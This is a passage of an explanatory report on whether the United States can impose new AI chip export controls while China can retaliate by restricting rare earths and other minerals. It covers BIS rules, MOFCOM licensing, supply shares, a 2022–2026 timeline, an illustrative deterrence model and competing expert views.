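# Whether the United States can impose new AI chip export controls when China can cut off supplies in return

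## What each country can withhold from the other

The United States and China each sell goods that the other's industry needs and cannot quickly replace. American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models, and supply much of the software and machinery that factories elsewhere use to make them. China refines most of the world's rare earths, seventeen metallic elements used in magnets, electronics and weapons, and leads the supply of several lesser-known materials. In October 2022 the United States began to keep advanced AI chips from Chinese buyers through export controls, which forbid sending listed items to certain countries, users or uses without a government licence. In July 2023 China began to put export controls on minerals. Officials and analysts have since argued over whether China's ability to retaliate with its own controls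 now limits what the United States can do, or whether allies, new suppliers and America's own ways to escalate keep that limit weak.

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, filed a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of computing power from American chips in foreign data centres. The next day China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which runs the country's export licensing, threatened countermeasures, according to the state-run newspaper Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). MOFCOM could carry out such a threat within a week and without a new law. For example, a factory in Ohio might build car motors with magnets that contain dysprosium, one of the "heavy" rare earths that are hardest to obtain outside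 China. Its supplier would need a MOFCOM licence to ship the magnets. If officials in Beijing refused or delayed the licence, the factory would run down its stock. Carmakers in the Midwest would then complain to their senators about the threat to their assembly lines.

### Three meanings of "can"

Whether Washington can impose the rule anyway depends on whether "can" means the legal power to act alone, the practical power to deny China the chips without allied help, or the political ability to withstand China's response.

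The legal power is fairly plain. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress told the President to control exports, re-exports and transfers of items under US jurisdiction, whether an American or a foreigner handles them. No other government has to consent. Congress did call multilateral controls the most effective and told the President to seek other governments' cooperation. It warned that unilateral controls, which one country imposes without waiting for its allies to adopt the same rule, generally work less well on goods widely available abroad. It also wanted controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy". A magnet shortage would surely affect the economy, so one can read that clause as requiring the government to consider retaliation, but not to give in to it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also act quickly. It issued its January 2026 rule,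 *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), without advance notice or public comment, because the 2018 act exempts it from both. The multilateral route is far slower. According to *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, new controls take three years on average in the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main forum for agreeing common lists, and Russia, as a member, can block them.

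In practice, the United States can only partly withhold advanced chips from China. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that companies find it extremely hard to make chips above its performance limits without American technology, software and tools. This gives Washington leverage over foreign chip factories. But BIS also conceded that its controls had not entirely stopped diversion to China, and described Chinese buyers using shell companies and foreign subsidiaries. A unilateral control therefore still depends on customs officers, chip factories and data-centre operators in countries that had no part in writing it.

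Political ability to bear the response depends on who gets hurt and how long they put up with it. China's retaliation capacity, its ability to harm another country in response to that country's controls, can matter even when MOFCOM does nothing, because officials who expect a magnet shortage may shelve a rule before anyone outside government has seen it. Few people deny that the President may lawfully sign a new chip control, and most accept that it would keep at least some chips out of China. The dispute is chiefly about whether the White House would still be enforcing it once car plants began to close.

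### One chip made in Taiwan

The H200 is an AI chip that Nvidia designs in California and TSMC manufactures in Taiwan. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use most of its export control tools at some point before the chip reaches a customer.

BIS first considers a chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 1,980 × 8, or 15,800. BIS reset its thresholds in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), after learning that chips just outside the 2022 controls trained AI models nearly as well as chips the controls covered. The main threshold is now a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H200's.

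The chip must also fall under American jurisdiction. BIS sets out the tests in *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. The regulations cover everything physically in the United States and everything of American origin, wherever it is. Under the de minimis rule, they also cover a foreign-made product if it contains enough controlled American content. For most destinations, including China, that means more than 25% of the product's value. The threshold is 10% for a few embargoed countries, and for some sensitive items any amount is enough. A chip built from scratch in Taiwan may contain no American parts and so fall outside this rule.

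The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Under BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, an advanced AI chip is covered if it is the direct product of listed American technology or software, or if it is made in a plant where even one essential machine, which can be a testing machine, is such a product. TSMC makes the H200 on production lines that use American tools throughout, so the chip is subject to US rules as soon as it leaves the line.

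Whether a controlled chip needs an export licence depends on its destination, recipient and intended use. Sales to buyers in China require one. Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse these applications. It then moved to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 falls within both limits. Among other conditions, the seller must have an independent American laboratory test the chips and must keep total shipments to China at or below half of what it ships to customers in the United States. Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States, so an H200 coming from Taiwan must first go through an American test laboratory to qualify. If it is shipped directly from Taiwan to China, the presumption of refusal still applies.

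BIS also checks the buyer against the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that may not receive specified American items without a licence. For some listed companies, BIS adds a footnote that applies a broader foreign direct product rule. This rule covers foreign-made items if the supplier knows that the company is a party to the sale or that the item will go into something the company has ordered. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended these restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule under the Busan truce of 30 October 2025, in which each side paused some of its controls.

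If a data centre in Malaysia orders the H200 instead, the sale needs a licence unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. BIS introduced this requirement in November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), and it also covers Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS now looks at remote customers as well. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), puts the trigger at 12 million TPP of compute (processing power available for AI work) supplied to companies with headquarters in China or other arms-embargoed countries. By the arithmetic above, that is about 760 H200s. The de minimis rule does not exempt the chip from this control, even when a foreign manufacturer has built it into a server. If the customer is an overseas branch of a Chinese company, it needs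 a licence wherever it is, as BIS restated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

A Chinese company might instead send TSMC its own chip design rather than buy from Nvidia. BIS had told factories to be wary of any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. It then found that a customer could order a chip just under that threshold and have another firm package it into a more powerful one. Since January 2025, BIS has presumed that advanced logic chips exceed the threshold unless the factory or packaging firm overcomes that presumption, for instance by showing that the designer is on an approved list.

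The same legal powers extend well beyond AI chips. During the trade fight of 2025, the Trump administration used them to cut off chip-design software and ethane, a raw material for plastics, and to suspend existing licences for aviation equipment and machine tools. CSIS objects that ethane has no clear bearing on national security. It may be right, but the episode gives a fair idea of what the United States can withhold if it chooses items only by how much China needs them, regardless of how sensitive they are.

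### How MOFCOM's licences work

China had restricted minerals before, most famously rare earth shipments to Japan in 2010, but it had no single export control statute until the Export Control Law of 2020. The Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025) highlights the law's Article 44, which lets authorities pursue violations outside China, and Article 48, which allows countermeasures against any country that endangers China's security or interests by "abusing" export controls. Regulations that took effect on 1 December 2024 merged several lists of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and gave MOFCOM power to act when a third country passes controlled goods along. They also created a list of restricted foreign end users much like the American Entity List.

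To export a listed mineral, a company must apply to MOFCOM, where officials consider the end user and the end use. They can approve, refuse or delay the application. The process also gives them information. Carnegie describes the early licensing rounds as mapping tools that Chinese officials used to measure where the minerals went and which industries were affected by losing them.

A ban removes that discretion for the buyers it covers. MOFCOM's notice of December 2024 prohibited exports of dual-use items to American military users or for military purposes. A second clause said that China would generally not allow exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and set stricter checks on graphite. MOFCOM has suspended the second clause until 27 January 2027 but kept the military ban in force (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export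 control on strategic metals*, 2026). Civilian American buyers therefore need licences again, as they did in 2023.

A licence requirement can restrict supply as much as a ban. China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths in April 2025, without banning their export. Shipments slowed at once and, according to CSIS, had stopped to every country by mid-May. In *Hall of Mirrors*, the Belgian Egmont Institute accepts Beijing's claim that such measures are not bans but sees little substance in the distinction. The distinction still matters in negotiations, because MOFCOM, China's commerce ministry, can ease licensing restrictions one buyer at a time, favour a civilian carmaker over a missile factory, and deny that anything has changed.

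In October 2025 Beijing also copied the extraterritorial reach of the American rules. MOFCOM announced that it would require licences for foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value, compared with the usual American de minimis threshold of 25%. The package included a 50% ownership test and singled out advanced logic and memory chips. China suspended these provisions under the Busan truce. Earlier that year, Carnegie had doubted whether Beijing could police foreign companies as Washington does, because it has little experience of doing so, and the October rules have not yet been tested for long.

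China's Ministry of Commerce now retaliates much faster against American actions. Its early controls came months after the actions that provoked them, while later ones followed in a day or two, according to *Security Holism* (Combs, 2025), testimony to a congressional commission by an analyst at the consultancy Trivium China. Combs also explains that Beijing prefers restricting minerals to imposing tariffs because tariffs hurt both sides, while withholding a few hundred tonnes of an obscure metal costs China very little.

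### Minerals, magnets and older parts

Rare earths occur widely, but they are mixed together and so chemically alike that separating them takes long chains of acid and solvent baths. Two of the light rare earths, neodymium and praseodymium, make up most of the rare earth content of the strongest permanent magnets, which are otherwise mainly iron. Small additions of heavy rare earths, mainly dysprosium and terbium, keep those magnets working at high temperatures inside a car motor or a missile. Gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite are not rare earths, though news reports often group them with rare earths.

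The ore passes through several industries before it becomes part of a motor. A mine produces ore and a crude concentrate. A refinery separates the individual elements, and other plants turn them into metals and alloys. A magnet maker presses and bakes the alloy powder, then cuts and magnetises the result. Each stage can be a chokepoint, a part of a supply chain so concentrated in one country that its government can deny others the product. China's share rises from roughly 70% of mining to over 90% of magnets, and Combs identifies processing, more than mining, as the main bottleneck. An American mine does little for the Ohio factory if its ore must be refined in China.

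The shares below are rounded. The shares for minerals and magnets are in line with estimates for 2024 from the US Geological Survey, the International Energy Agency and industry. The shares for chips and circuit boards are rougher.

| What China can withhold | Its share of world supply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | About 99% of primary production | Radar and radio chips, power electronics, LEDs |
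| Germanium | About 60% of refined output | Infrared optics, fibre-optic cable, some chips |
| Antimony | About 60% of mining | Ammunition, night-vision equipment, flame retardants |
| Graphite | Nearly 80% of natural graphite mining; over 90% of battery-grade refining | Battery anodes, high-temperature furnace parts |
| Light rare earths | About 70% of all rare earth mining; about 90% of refining | Magnets, catalysts, glass and wafer polishing |
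| Heavy rare earths | Nearly all refining | Heat-resistant magnets, lasers, protective coatings |
| Rare earth magnets | Over 90% | Motors in cars, drones and missiles; wind turbines; hard disks |
| Older-generation chips | About a third of manufacturing capacity | Cars, appliances, industrial and military equipment |
| Server parts | No single figure; about half of printed circuit boards | Data centres, telecoms equipment |

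China's share of world supply is only a rough guide to American exposure. Carnegie estimated that China meets more than half of US demand for twenty-four critical minerals and more than 90% for rare earths. Some exposure is indirect, because a Japanese magnet maker that loses its Chinese dysprosium will soon struggle to supply its American customers.

Chipmaking needs some of these materials directly. Gallium and germanium go into specialised chips for radar, radio and optical links, although AI processors are made of silicon. Factories polish wafers with compounds of cerium, a light rare earth, and coat the inside of etching machines with yttrium, usually classed as a heavy one. The furnaces that grow silicon crystals contain high-purity graphite. Chip factories use modest amounts of these materials and can pay almost any price for them, so only a severe shortage would stop production.

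Cars and weapons depend more directly on rare earths. An electric car contains a kilogram or more of rare earth magnets, and a petrol car has dozens of small ones in parts such as the steering and seats. Carmakers keep small stocks. Fighter aircraft and guided missiles need smaller quantities, but to exacting specifications and with few substitutes. Combs judged that Beijing chose the seven rare earths it restricted in April 2025 for their effect on defence and aerospace rather than on general industry, though carmakers also faced shortages. China's response to a chip control is therefore unlikely to hit chip factories, and would mostly harm people other than those the control was meant to protect. This is a large part of why the two sides disagree more about whether the United States is politically able to impose new controls than about the law or the technology.

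### The main rounds, 2022 to 2026

Dates up to April 2025 mostly follow the timeline in Combs; later ones come from CSIS, the Egmont Institute, BIS documents and Global Times.

| Date | Government | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | United States | Licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
| 3 July 2023 | China | Licences for gallium and germanium |
| 17 October 2023 | United States | Wider chip thresholds and more destinations |
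| 20 October 2023 | China | Licences for graphite |
| 21 December 2023 | China | Ban on exports of rare earth processing equipment |
| 15 September 2024 | China | Licences for antimony |
| 2 December 2024 | United States | Controls on more chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory |
| 3 December 2024 | China | Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States |
| January 2025 | United States | AI Diffusion Rule (worldwide chip licensing, never enforced) and checks for chip factories |
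| 4 February 2025 | China | Licences for tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium |
| 4 April 2025 | China | Licences for seven rare earths |
| May 2025 | United States | Restrictions on chip-design software and ethane |
| June 2025 | Both | Rare earth licences in exchange for lifting the new US controls |
| 29 September 2025 | United States | Affiliates Rule |
| 9 October 2025 | China | Five more rare earths and the 0.1% content rule |
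| 30 October 2025 | Both | Busan truce |
| January 2026 | China | Export controls aimed at Japan |
| 15 January 2026 | United States | Case-by-case licences for H200-class chips to China |
| 31 May 2026 | United States | Guidance confirming licences for Chinese companies' overseas units |
| 16 November 2026 | United States | Rule on remote access and five diversion-risk countries |
| 24 November 2026 | China | Suspension of the December 2024 mineral ban extended to 27 January 2027 |

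## The case that China's power to retaliate limits new US controls

The economist Adam Posen made the best-known statement of this position in Foreign Affairs in the spring of 2025, during the US-China tariff fight: "It is China that has escalation dominance in this trade war." Escalation dominance is the ability to increase the harm from a conflict at each step to a level the other side is less able or willing to bear. Posen was writing about tariffs, but the argument also applies to chip controls, because China can respond to either by restricting supplies of the same minerals. He advised the United States to seek a détente until it depended less on Chinese goods.

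The view that China's power to retaliate limits new US controls has become conventional wisdom in Washington, according to Fishman's *How to Fight an Economic War* (2026), which reports that some Trump officials even quote the former Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping's advice to "hide your strength, bide your time". Fishman, who directs a geoeconomics centre at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the view is wrong, so he has no motive to exaggerate its popularity. Al Majalla's *There's no need to fear China's economy* suggested in May 2026 that American officials may privately concede the point "for now", though that is a guess about private opinion. In *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, the consultant Paul Triolo writes that China's rare earth licensing "will constrain U.S. action targeting China for a decade", at a minimum.

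Proponents of this view argue that China earns little from the materials it withholds, and that other countries need years to replace them. The shortages hurt carmakers and weapons makers within weeks, though most of these companies have no stake in the AI chip trade. Any benefit to the United States from a chip control takes years to appear. They conclude that an elected government will hold back from imposing new controls.

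### Cheap to withhold, slow to replace

Fishman gives the starkest figures for this case, though he rejects its conclusion. In 2024 China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets. Researchers at the US Geological Survey estimate that losing 30% of America's supply of one rare earth, neodymium, would cut US output by 2.2%, or more than $600 billion. That figure comes from a model, and China left neodymium itself off the list of seven rare earths it restricted in April 2025, although it did restrict magnets that combine neodymium with listed elements. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, the United States would lose more than $17 for every dollar China gave up by ending all its rare earth and magnet exports.

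Even a cutoff that hurts the United States more than China is no use to Beijing if American buyers can quickly find another supplier. At the start of 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its medical masks from China, and when Beijing kept them for its own hospitals, American stores ran out. Within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. Refined rare earths take longer to replace. Fishman says a mining project typically takes nine years to reach production. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the United States can break China's hold in two years, which is optimistic and would still leave the country exposed until then.

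Combs says the gap is so wide because China has more workable deposits of more minerals, its engineers have long practice in processing them, and its refineries sell to nearby battery and magnet makers. He puts China a decade or more ahead of most competitors in many minerals. Some minerals are also mainly byproducts. Producers recover most gallium while making aluminium and most germanium while refining zinc, so a higher gallium price alone will not lead companies to open gallium mines.

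The Carnegie Endowment describes the contest as one between "rocks" and "chips". China controls the upstream end of the supply chain, which provides raw materials and intermediate goods, while the United States and its allies control the designs and most advanced machines downstream. This difference also affects how quickly each side's restrictions take effect. AI chips that a Chinese company installed before a ban keep running for years, and Chinese buyers used the gaps between American rules to stockpile more. Carmakers, however, use up magnets as they build cars, so a carmaker with a few weeks' stock needs another delivery within weeks.

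In February 2025, after China had banned gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States, Carnegie expected price spikes and rerouted shipments more than "true industrial chaos". It was most worried about a cut-off of rare earth magnets, because no supply chain outside China could fill the immediate gap. Two months later, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. The case that China can limit new US controls therefore rests mostly on magnets and the heavy rare earths in them, and much less on the metals China restricted first, in 2023.

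Within weeks of those licences, Ford had temporarily closed its Explorer factory and Raytheon was looking for a mineral it needs for Tomahawk missiles. *China’s rare earth export restrictions threaten Washington’s military primacy* (Matthews, 2025) points out that F-35 fighters need dysprosium for their electric motors, and that jet engines and high-frequency radar need yttrium. Triolo adds that every American missile guidance system contains rare earth magnets, and doubts that MOFCOM will ever license them for US military use.

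The military examples may support the case less than they seem to, although they are its most alarming part. MOFCOM has kept its military ban throughout the truce, so Washington cannot expect to regain the banned supplies by shelving a chip rule. If it issues one, it mainly risks losing the civilian supply, along with whatever still reaches weapons makers through civilian suppliers and third countries.

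Civilian shortages are also the ones voters feel. An autoworker can lose shifts in June because China retaliated against a rule BIS issued in May. The rule's benefit might be that a Chinese laboratory trains a somewhat weaker model two years later, which no voter will observe. Chinese exporters also lose sales, but China's leaders do not face an election over those losses. Fishman, who does not favor the conclusion that retaliation limits new controls, calls a low tolerance for pain Washington's "Achilles' heel" in economic conflicts and says the White House has tended to back off its tariffs as soon as markets dip.

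### The tipping point

Suppose Washington values a new control at B, thinks China will retaliate with probability p, and expects that retaliation to cost C. According to the argument, Washington will impose the control only if B is greater than the expected cost of retaliation, p × C, which means p must be less than B/C.

If B is 10 and C is 40, the tipping point is 10/40, or 25%. If C falls to 20, the tipping point rises to 50%, and Washington can accept twice the risk. The table starts from an assumed 40% chance of retaliation and changes one thing at a time. All the numbers here and in the table are illustrative.

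| Illustrative case | B | C | Tipping point (B/C) | p | p × C | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 40 | 25% | 40% | 16 | Holds back |
| Substitutes halve the cost of retaliation | 10 | 20 | 50% | 40% | 8 | Acts |
| Allies adopt the same control, so it denies China more | 18 | 40 | 45% | 40% | 16 | Acts |
| An American counter-threat makes Beijing hesitate | 10 | 40 | 25% | 20% | 8 | Acts |
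| The White House counts distant benefits at half their value | 5 | 40 | 12.5% | 40% | 16 | Holds back |

Substitutes and stockpiles reduce the harm a Chinese cut-off would do to the United States. Allies that join the controls mainly increase the controls' benefit, since a Chinese buyer turned away by an American supplier cannot then go to a Dutch or Japanese one. Allies can also reduce the harm from a cut-off if they have minerals or magnets to sell. But they can increase it too, since a cut-off aimed at Japan or South Korea would soon reach their American customers. Combs thinks America's partners would resist new controls on chipmaking equipment more than in 2023 because they have more to lose. Matthews points out that Beijing can tailor its restrictions to particular countries, which lets it deter them from helping. Counter-threats are meant to make Beijing less likely to retaliate,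 but if it retaliates anyway and Washington carries out its threat, the dispute may escalate and do the United States more harm.

In the model, p should be the *extra* chance of retaliation that the control creates. Suppose there is a 30% chance that China will restrict magnets next year over tariffs, whatever BIS does, and a new chip rule would raise that to 50%. Then p is 20 percentage points, and using the full 50% would overstate China's deterrent.

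The other concerns the word "limits". With C at 40 and p at 40%, Washington drops any control it values at less than 16 and goes ahead with the rest. The position therefore predicts fewer and narrower controls, with more delays and exemptions, so a single new rule does not refute it. It is harder to test than its holders sometimes admit, because a rule that officials drop at the drafting stage leaves little trace.

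The model is a simplified version of a game that the strategist Daniel Ellsberg described in a 1959 lecture. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), the victim of a threat can resist or comply, and the threatener can punish or not. Ellsberg saw that threats are inherently hard to believe because carrying them out usually harms the threatener. By Fishman's figures, this is less of a problem for a threat to withhold rare earths than for most threats. Ellsberg also stressed that the payoffs and risks are subjective, so Washington's own estimates of p and C are what restrain it, and MOFCOM can try to raise them with a well-timed statement. American officials may not know C well. Combs found that companies at high risk of a shortage keep quiet about it for fear that competitors will take advantage and investors will flee.

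That estimate of p has probably gone up. Beijing threatened rare earth controls during the trade war of 2019 and 2020 but never introduced them, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Rare Earths Chokehold*. At the time, China lacked many of the legal powers it needed to retaliate. When the first Trump administration put the telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, Chinese officials had no equivalent way to punish American companies, according to Medeiros and Polk (2025), in *China's New Economic Weapons*. They have one now, and Medeiros and Polk judge that Beijing is using it to "change the calculus for how far US policymakers can go". Liu (2025), in *China's Long Economic War*, finds that China has abandoned its earlier restraint towards the United States.

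In *The Hidden Risk of Rising U.S.-PRC Tensions*, Luck and Gray argue that Washington should make this sort of calculation routinely. They say it has looked for China's chokepoints, often without fully anticipating retaliation, and they want the Commerce Department to lead a study of American exposure to inform future controls. One of their examples is the electrical transformers that data centres need, which China makes in high volume. Beijing could therefore also respond to a chip control by restricting transformer exports, which would slow the construction of data centres that use American chips.

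Triolo reaches the same practical conclusion with a simpler argument. He complains that nobody carried out a cost-benefit analysis of the October 2022 controls, and he sees little evidence that they slowed Chinese AI. Someone who puts B close to zero will oppose a new control at almost any p. That is an argument that the United States *should not* act, and it would hold even if China had no minerals to withhold. Someone who believes chip controls are very valuable can still conclude that Washington will be deterred from imposing them.

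### Controls as bargaining chips

Kate Koren, Scott Kennedy, Philip Luck and Ilaria Mazzocco of CSIS blame Washington for much of its predicament. Until recently, they argue, American officials did not bargain with export controls. They adjusted them when an adversary changed its behaviour, technology made an item less risky or a new threat appeared. In 2025 the Trump administration imposed controls to gain leverage over China, then lifted them in exchange for rare earth licences. By doing so, they write, the United States "lost its ability to use the tool as intended". CSIS says that because controls had become part of the negotiations, after the truce at Busan Washington in effect paused every export control action that might be seen to affect China. BIS ended that pause no later than November 2026, when it issued the remote access rule.

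The CSIS complaint is separate from the claim that China deters American controls by threatening supply, because either could hold without the other. If Australia began refining enough dysprosium tomorrow to supply every American carmaker, C would fall sharply and most of the argument about supply would no longer hold. But allies who had watched Washington trade away one "non-negotiable" control would still wonder how long the next would last, and they might fear being left to enforce it alone. If Washington had never offered to trade a control for anything, a cut-off of magnets would still have closed car plants.

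The two claims do reinforce each other. Once Beijing has seen that retaliation can get a chip control eased, it has more reason to retaliate against the next one, which raises p. Bargaining can also lower B. When the United States briefly restricted chip-design software in 2025, Beijing moved money to Chinese software companies. Washington lifted the restriction a few weeks later, but the Chinese drive for substitutes continued, so the United States lost some future leverage for the sake of a short negotiation.

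CSIS recommends that Washington reserve export controls for real security needs, stop using them as offensive economic tools, and build smaller coalitions of allies that can agree on controls quickly. A President could start at once because these steps don't depend on opening new mines. It is less certain that Beijing would trust this restraint, since any later President could consider the controls again.

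### Beijing's account of its own controls

Chinese officials describe their mineral controls as lawful answers to American overreach. On the day it announced the December 2024 ban, MOFCOM accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security, weaponizing trade and technology, and abusing export controls. Combs quotes that statement as a sign that officials had become more direct about the ban's retaliatory purpose. MOFCOM said much the same about the American remote access rule in November 2026. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called that rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said it was contrary to the understandings the two sides had reached, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

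The history gives this account some support. Medeiros and Polk trace China's new tools to American and allied actions between 2019 and 2022, beginning with the US listing of Huawei. Two weeks later, China's commerce ministry announced its own list of "unreliable" foreign companies. They call the American chip controls of October 2022 a turning point that led Chinese officials to put export controls at the centre of their own economic coercion. Beijing can fairly say that Washington used such tools first and that China modelled its own on them.

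China says it controls these minerals because they have military uses. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, told Global Times that the controls protect national security and help prevent greater international instability. But Combs finds that only a moderate share of the controlled items reasonably fit the dual-use description. Tu Xinquan, who heads a research institute on the World Trade Organization in Beijing, was blunter, calling the rare earth licences a calibrated escalation to gain leverage over the American defence supply chain, as Defense One (2025) reported.

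MOFCOM's conduct suggests that both purposes are real. The lasting military ban looks like a security measure. But Zhou described the latest suspension of the wider mineral ban as a show of "goodwill and flexibility", and governments do not usually suspend non-proliferation rules as a gesture of goodwill. In November 2026 MOFCOM also threatened countermeasures if the United States should "insist on going its own way" (Global Times).

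The more Beijing would restrict minerals regardless of US policy, the less the United States gains by cancelling a chip control. Combs believes that China would much rather have stable trade and uses mineral controls only when it sees a material threat. If so, Washington can keep the minerals flowing by holding back. Medeiros and Polk (Polk co-founded the consultancy where Combs works) saw signs from late 2024 that China was also using controls to keep other countries dependent on its supply, whatever Washington did. Xing and Hu (2026) fall somewhere between the two in *China’s Strategic Design and Cautious Calibration of Rare Earth Leverage*, a paper for the Singapore institute RSIS. They describe the mineral controls as a carefully calibrated tool of foreign policy, and they see the October 2025 restrictions both as a response to tighter American technology rules and as leverage for the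 upcoming meeting between Xi and Trump.

### The price of using the weapon

The main weakness of this position is that China reduces its leverage by using it. Carnegie calls the Chinese edge "potent—but potentially eroding". When MOFCOM cuts off a mineral, the price outside China rises, as antimony's did by 40% after the December 2024 ban. Higher prices and the fear of another cut-off then encourage investment in mines and refineries elsewhere. Carnegie concludes that Beijing must look for materials whose loss will hurt its rivals without letting them diversify quickly and together.

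China risks more than the $3.4 billion in yearly exports, because with each cut-off it also loses some future customers and some power over the ones who stay. Beijing therefore has a reason to save cut-offs for the controls it objects to most. It might respond to a modest American rule with only a protest and a few sanctions on defence companies that sell nothing in China.

Those who think the limit is real answer that replacement supplies may come too late. If the next few years matter most in AI, a refinery that opens in 2034 will be too late to protect the United States from retaliation against a chip control that the White House is considering now. Triolo says a solution for missile magnets remains years away despite recent government investment. Combs doubts that American producers can match Chinese prices on the world market, and Carnegie notes that many new mines and refineries outside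 China missed their targets when mineral prices slumped. MOFCOM can cause a similar slump by approving licences again just as a competitor is looking for finance.

A cut-off pushes buyers to look for other suppliers, but fear of another may also deter some of the investment needed to end the threat. FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, warns that companies in third countries must now weigh the possibility of Chinese retaliation before they invest in American rare earth supply chains.

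The reply is strong against anyone who expects the United States to replace Chinese rare earths soon, but weaker against the more modest hope of reducing C. Triolo does not explain how he arrived at a decade, and Bessent's two-year estimate does not rest on a record of finished projects. C also does not have to fall to zero. In the illustrative starting case above, Washington held back because the chance of retaliation was 40% and the tipping point was only 25%. Cutting C from 40 to 25 would raise the tipping point to 40%, and any further reduction would be enough for Washington to act.

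## The case that the United States can still act

People who think Washington can still impose new chip controls rely on some mix of three claims: that the United States can hurt China more than China can hurt the United States at each step of a dispute, that China's hold over minerals weakens each time Beijing uses it, and that new refineries and allied suppliers will reduce the harm from a cut-off. These claims don't depend on each other. Two of the main advocates, Chris McGuire and Alvin Camba, disagree over whether the United States should want a short dispute or a long one.

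### A licence for every 14-nanometre chip

McGuire worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden and is now, like Fishman, at the Council on Foreign Relations. In early October 2025, in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, he rejected the idea that rare earths give China escalation dominance. He said that the United States has escalation dominance but has been unwilling to use it, and that China can escalate as if it had the advantage as long as Beijing expects the United States to remain unwilling.

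A week later MOFCOM announced that foreign companies would need its licence to use Chinese rare earths in making logic chips of 14 nanometres or below. The number labels a generation of manufacturing, and smaller numbers are newer. In *EMERGENCY POD* (Schneider and Ottinger, 2025), McGuire proposed that Washington respond by requiring its own licence for every chip of 14 nanometres or below that anyone ships to China, and for every product containing one.

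A rule based on a chip's manufacturing generation would reach much further than the existing controls. BIS now restricts AI chips by performance, so a 4-nanometre phone processor can be sold freely to most Chinese buyers, but the new rule would cover it. BIS already has the legal means to do this in the foreign direct product rule. McGuire recalls in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are We Ready?* that the first Trump administration used that rule to cut Huawei off from TSMC.

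The carmaker BYD shows how the licence would work. BYD makes most of what it needs, including older-generation chips and the ships that carry its cars abroad. But many of its cars use 4-nanometre chips for driver assistance, which BYD cannot make. Under McGuire's rule, TSMC would need a licence to ship them. If BIS delayed the application, BYD would use up its stock of chips, just as the Ohio motor factory would use up its magnets. McGuire guessed that BYD could not last long, though he gave no figure for its stock. The carmaker NIO and the phone maker Xiaomi would face the same problem.

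He wanted the American rule to start on 1 December 2025, the same day as China's, but he hoped that neither would take effect and thought it very likely that both governments would withdraw before then. He also liked answering a chip licence with a chip licence, because Beijing would then have to take the blame if it spread the dispute to other industries.

McGuire's testimony to a House subcommittee, *Protecting the Foundation* (2025), puts China's chip imports at $385 billion in 2024, more than it spent on any other good, including oil, and more than a hundred times what it earned from exporting rare earths and magnets. But this comparison overstates American leverage, because many of those chips are older types that the licence would not cover, and American, Taiwanese and Korean companies would lose the sales. A broad chip cut-off would be expensive for the countries imposing it, and McGuire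 says it could mean "no iPhones, no computers". Ellsberg's problem, that a threat is hard to believe when carrying it out harms the side making it, therefore applies more to this threat than to China's.

*Here's how Trump can hit China's economy where it really hurts* (Ma, 2025) reports several other steps that the consultancy Capital Economics said Washington could take. The United States could withhold aircraft parts or stop Microsoft from updating Windows, which runs on about 90% of China's laptops and PCs. Western companies also hold over 70% of the Chinese market for chip-design software. The most severe steps would be to freeze Chinese companies' dollar assets or limit their access to the SWIFT payment system. McGuire would threaten financial measures only in private, and use them only if Beijing took the dispute beyond technology.

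The United States could also try to stop foreign toolmakers from servicing China's chipmaking machines. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers still keep engineers at China's most advanced chip factories, and McGuire thinks China probably could not run its deep-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, without servicing from the Dutch company ASML. To stop ASML's servicing, Washington would have to persuade the Dutch government or end the exemption that shields Dutch companies from American rules.

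### Miller's reply

Chris Miller, who wrote the history *Chip War*, joined McGuire for the second interview and agreed with him about semiconductors. Chinese chip factories depend more on foreign materials than American factories do, so Washington could shut down much of China's production. Miller doubted that China could do the same with rare earths, because chip factories need only small volumes of them, many companies have stockpiles, and some might find other sources that Chinese officials could not detect.

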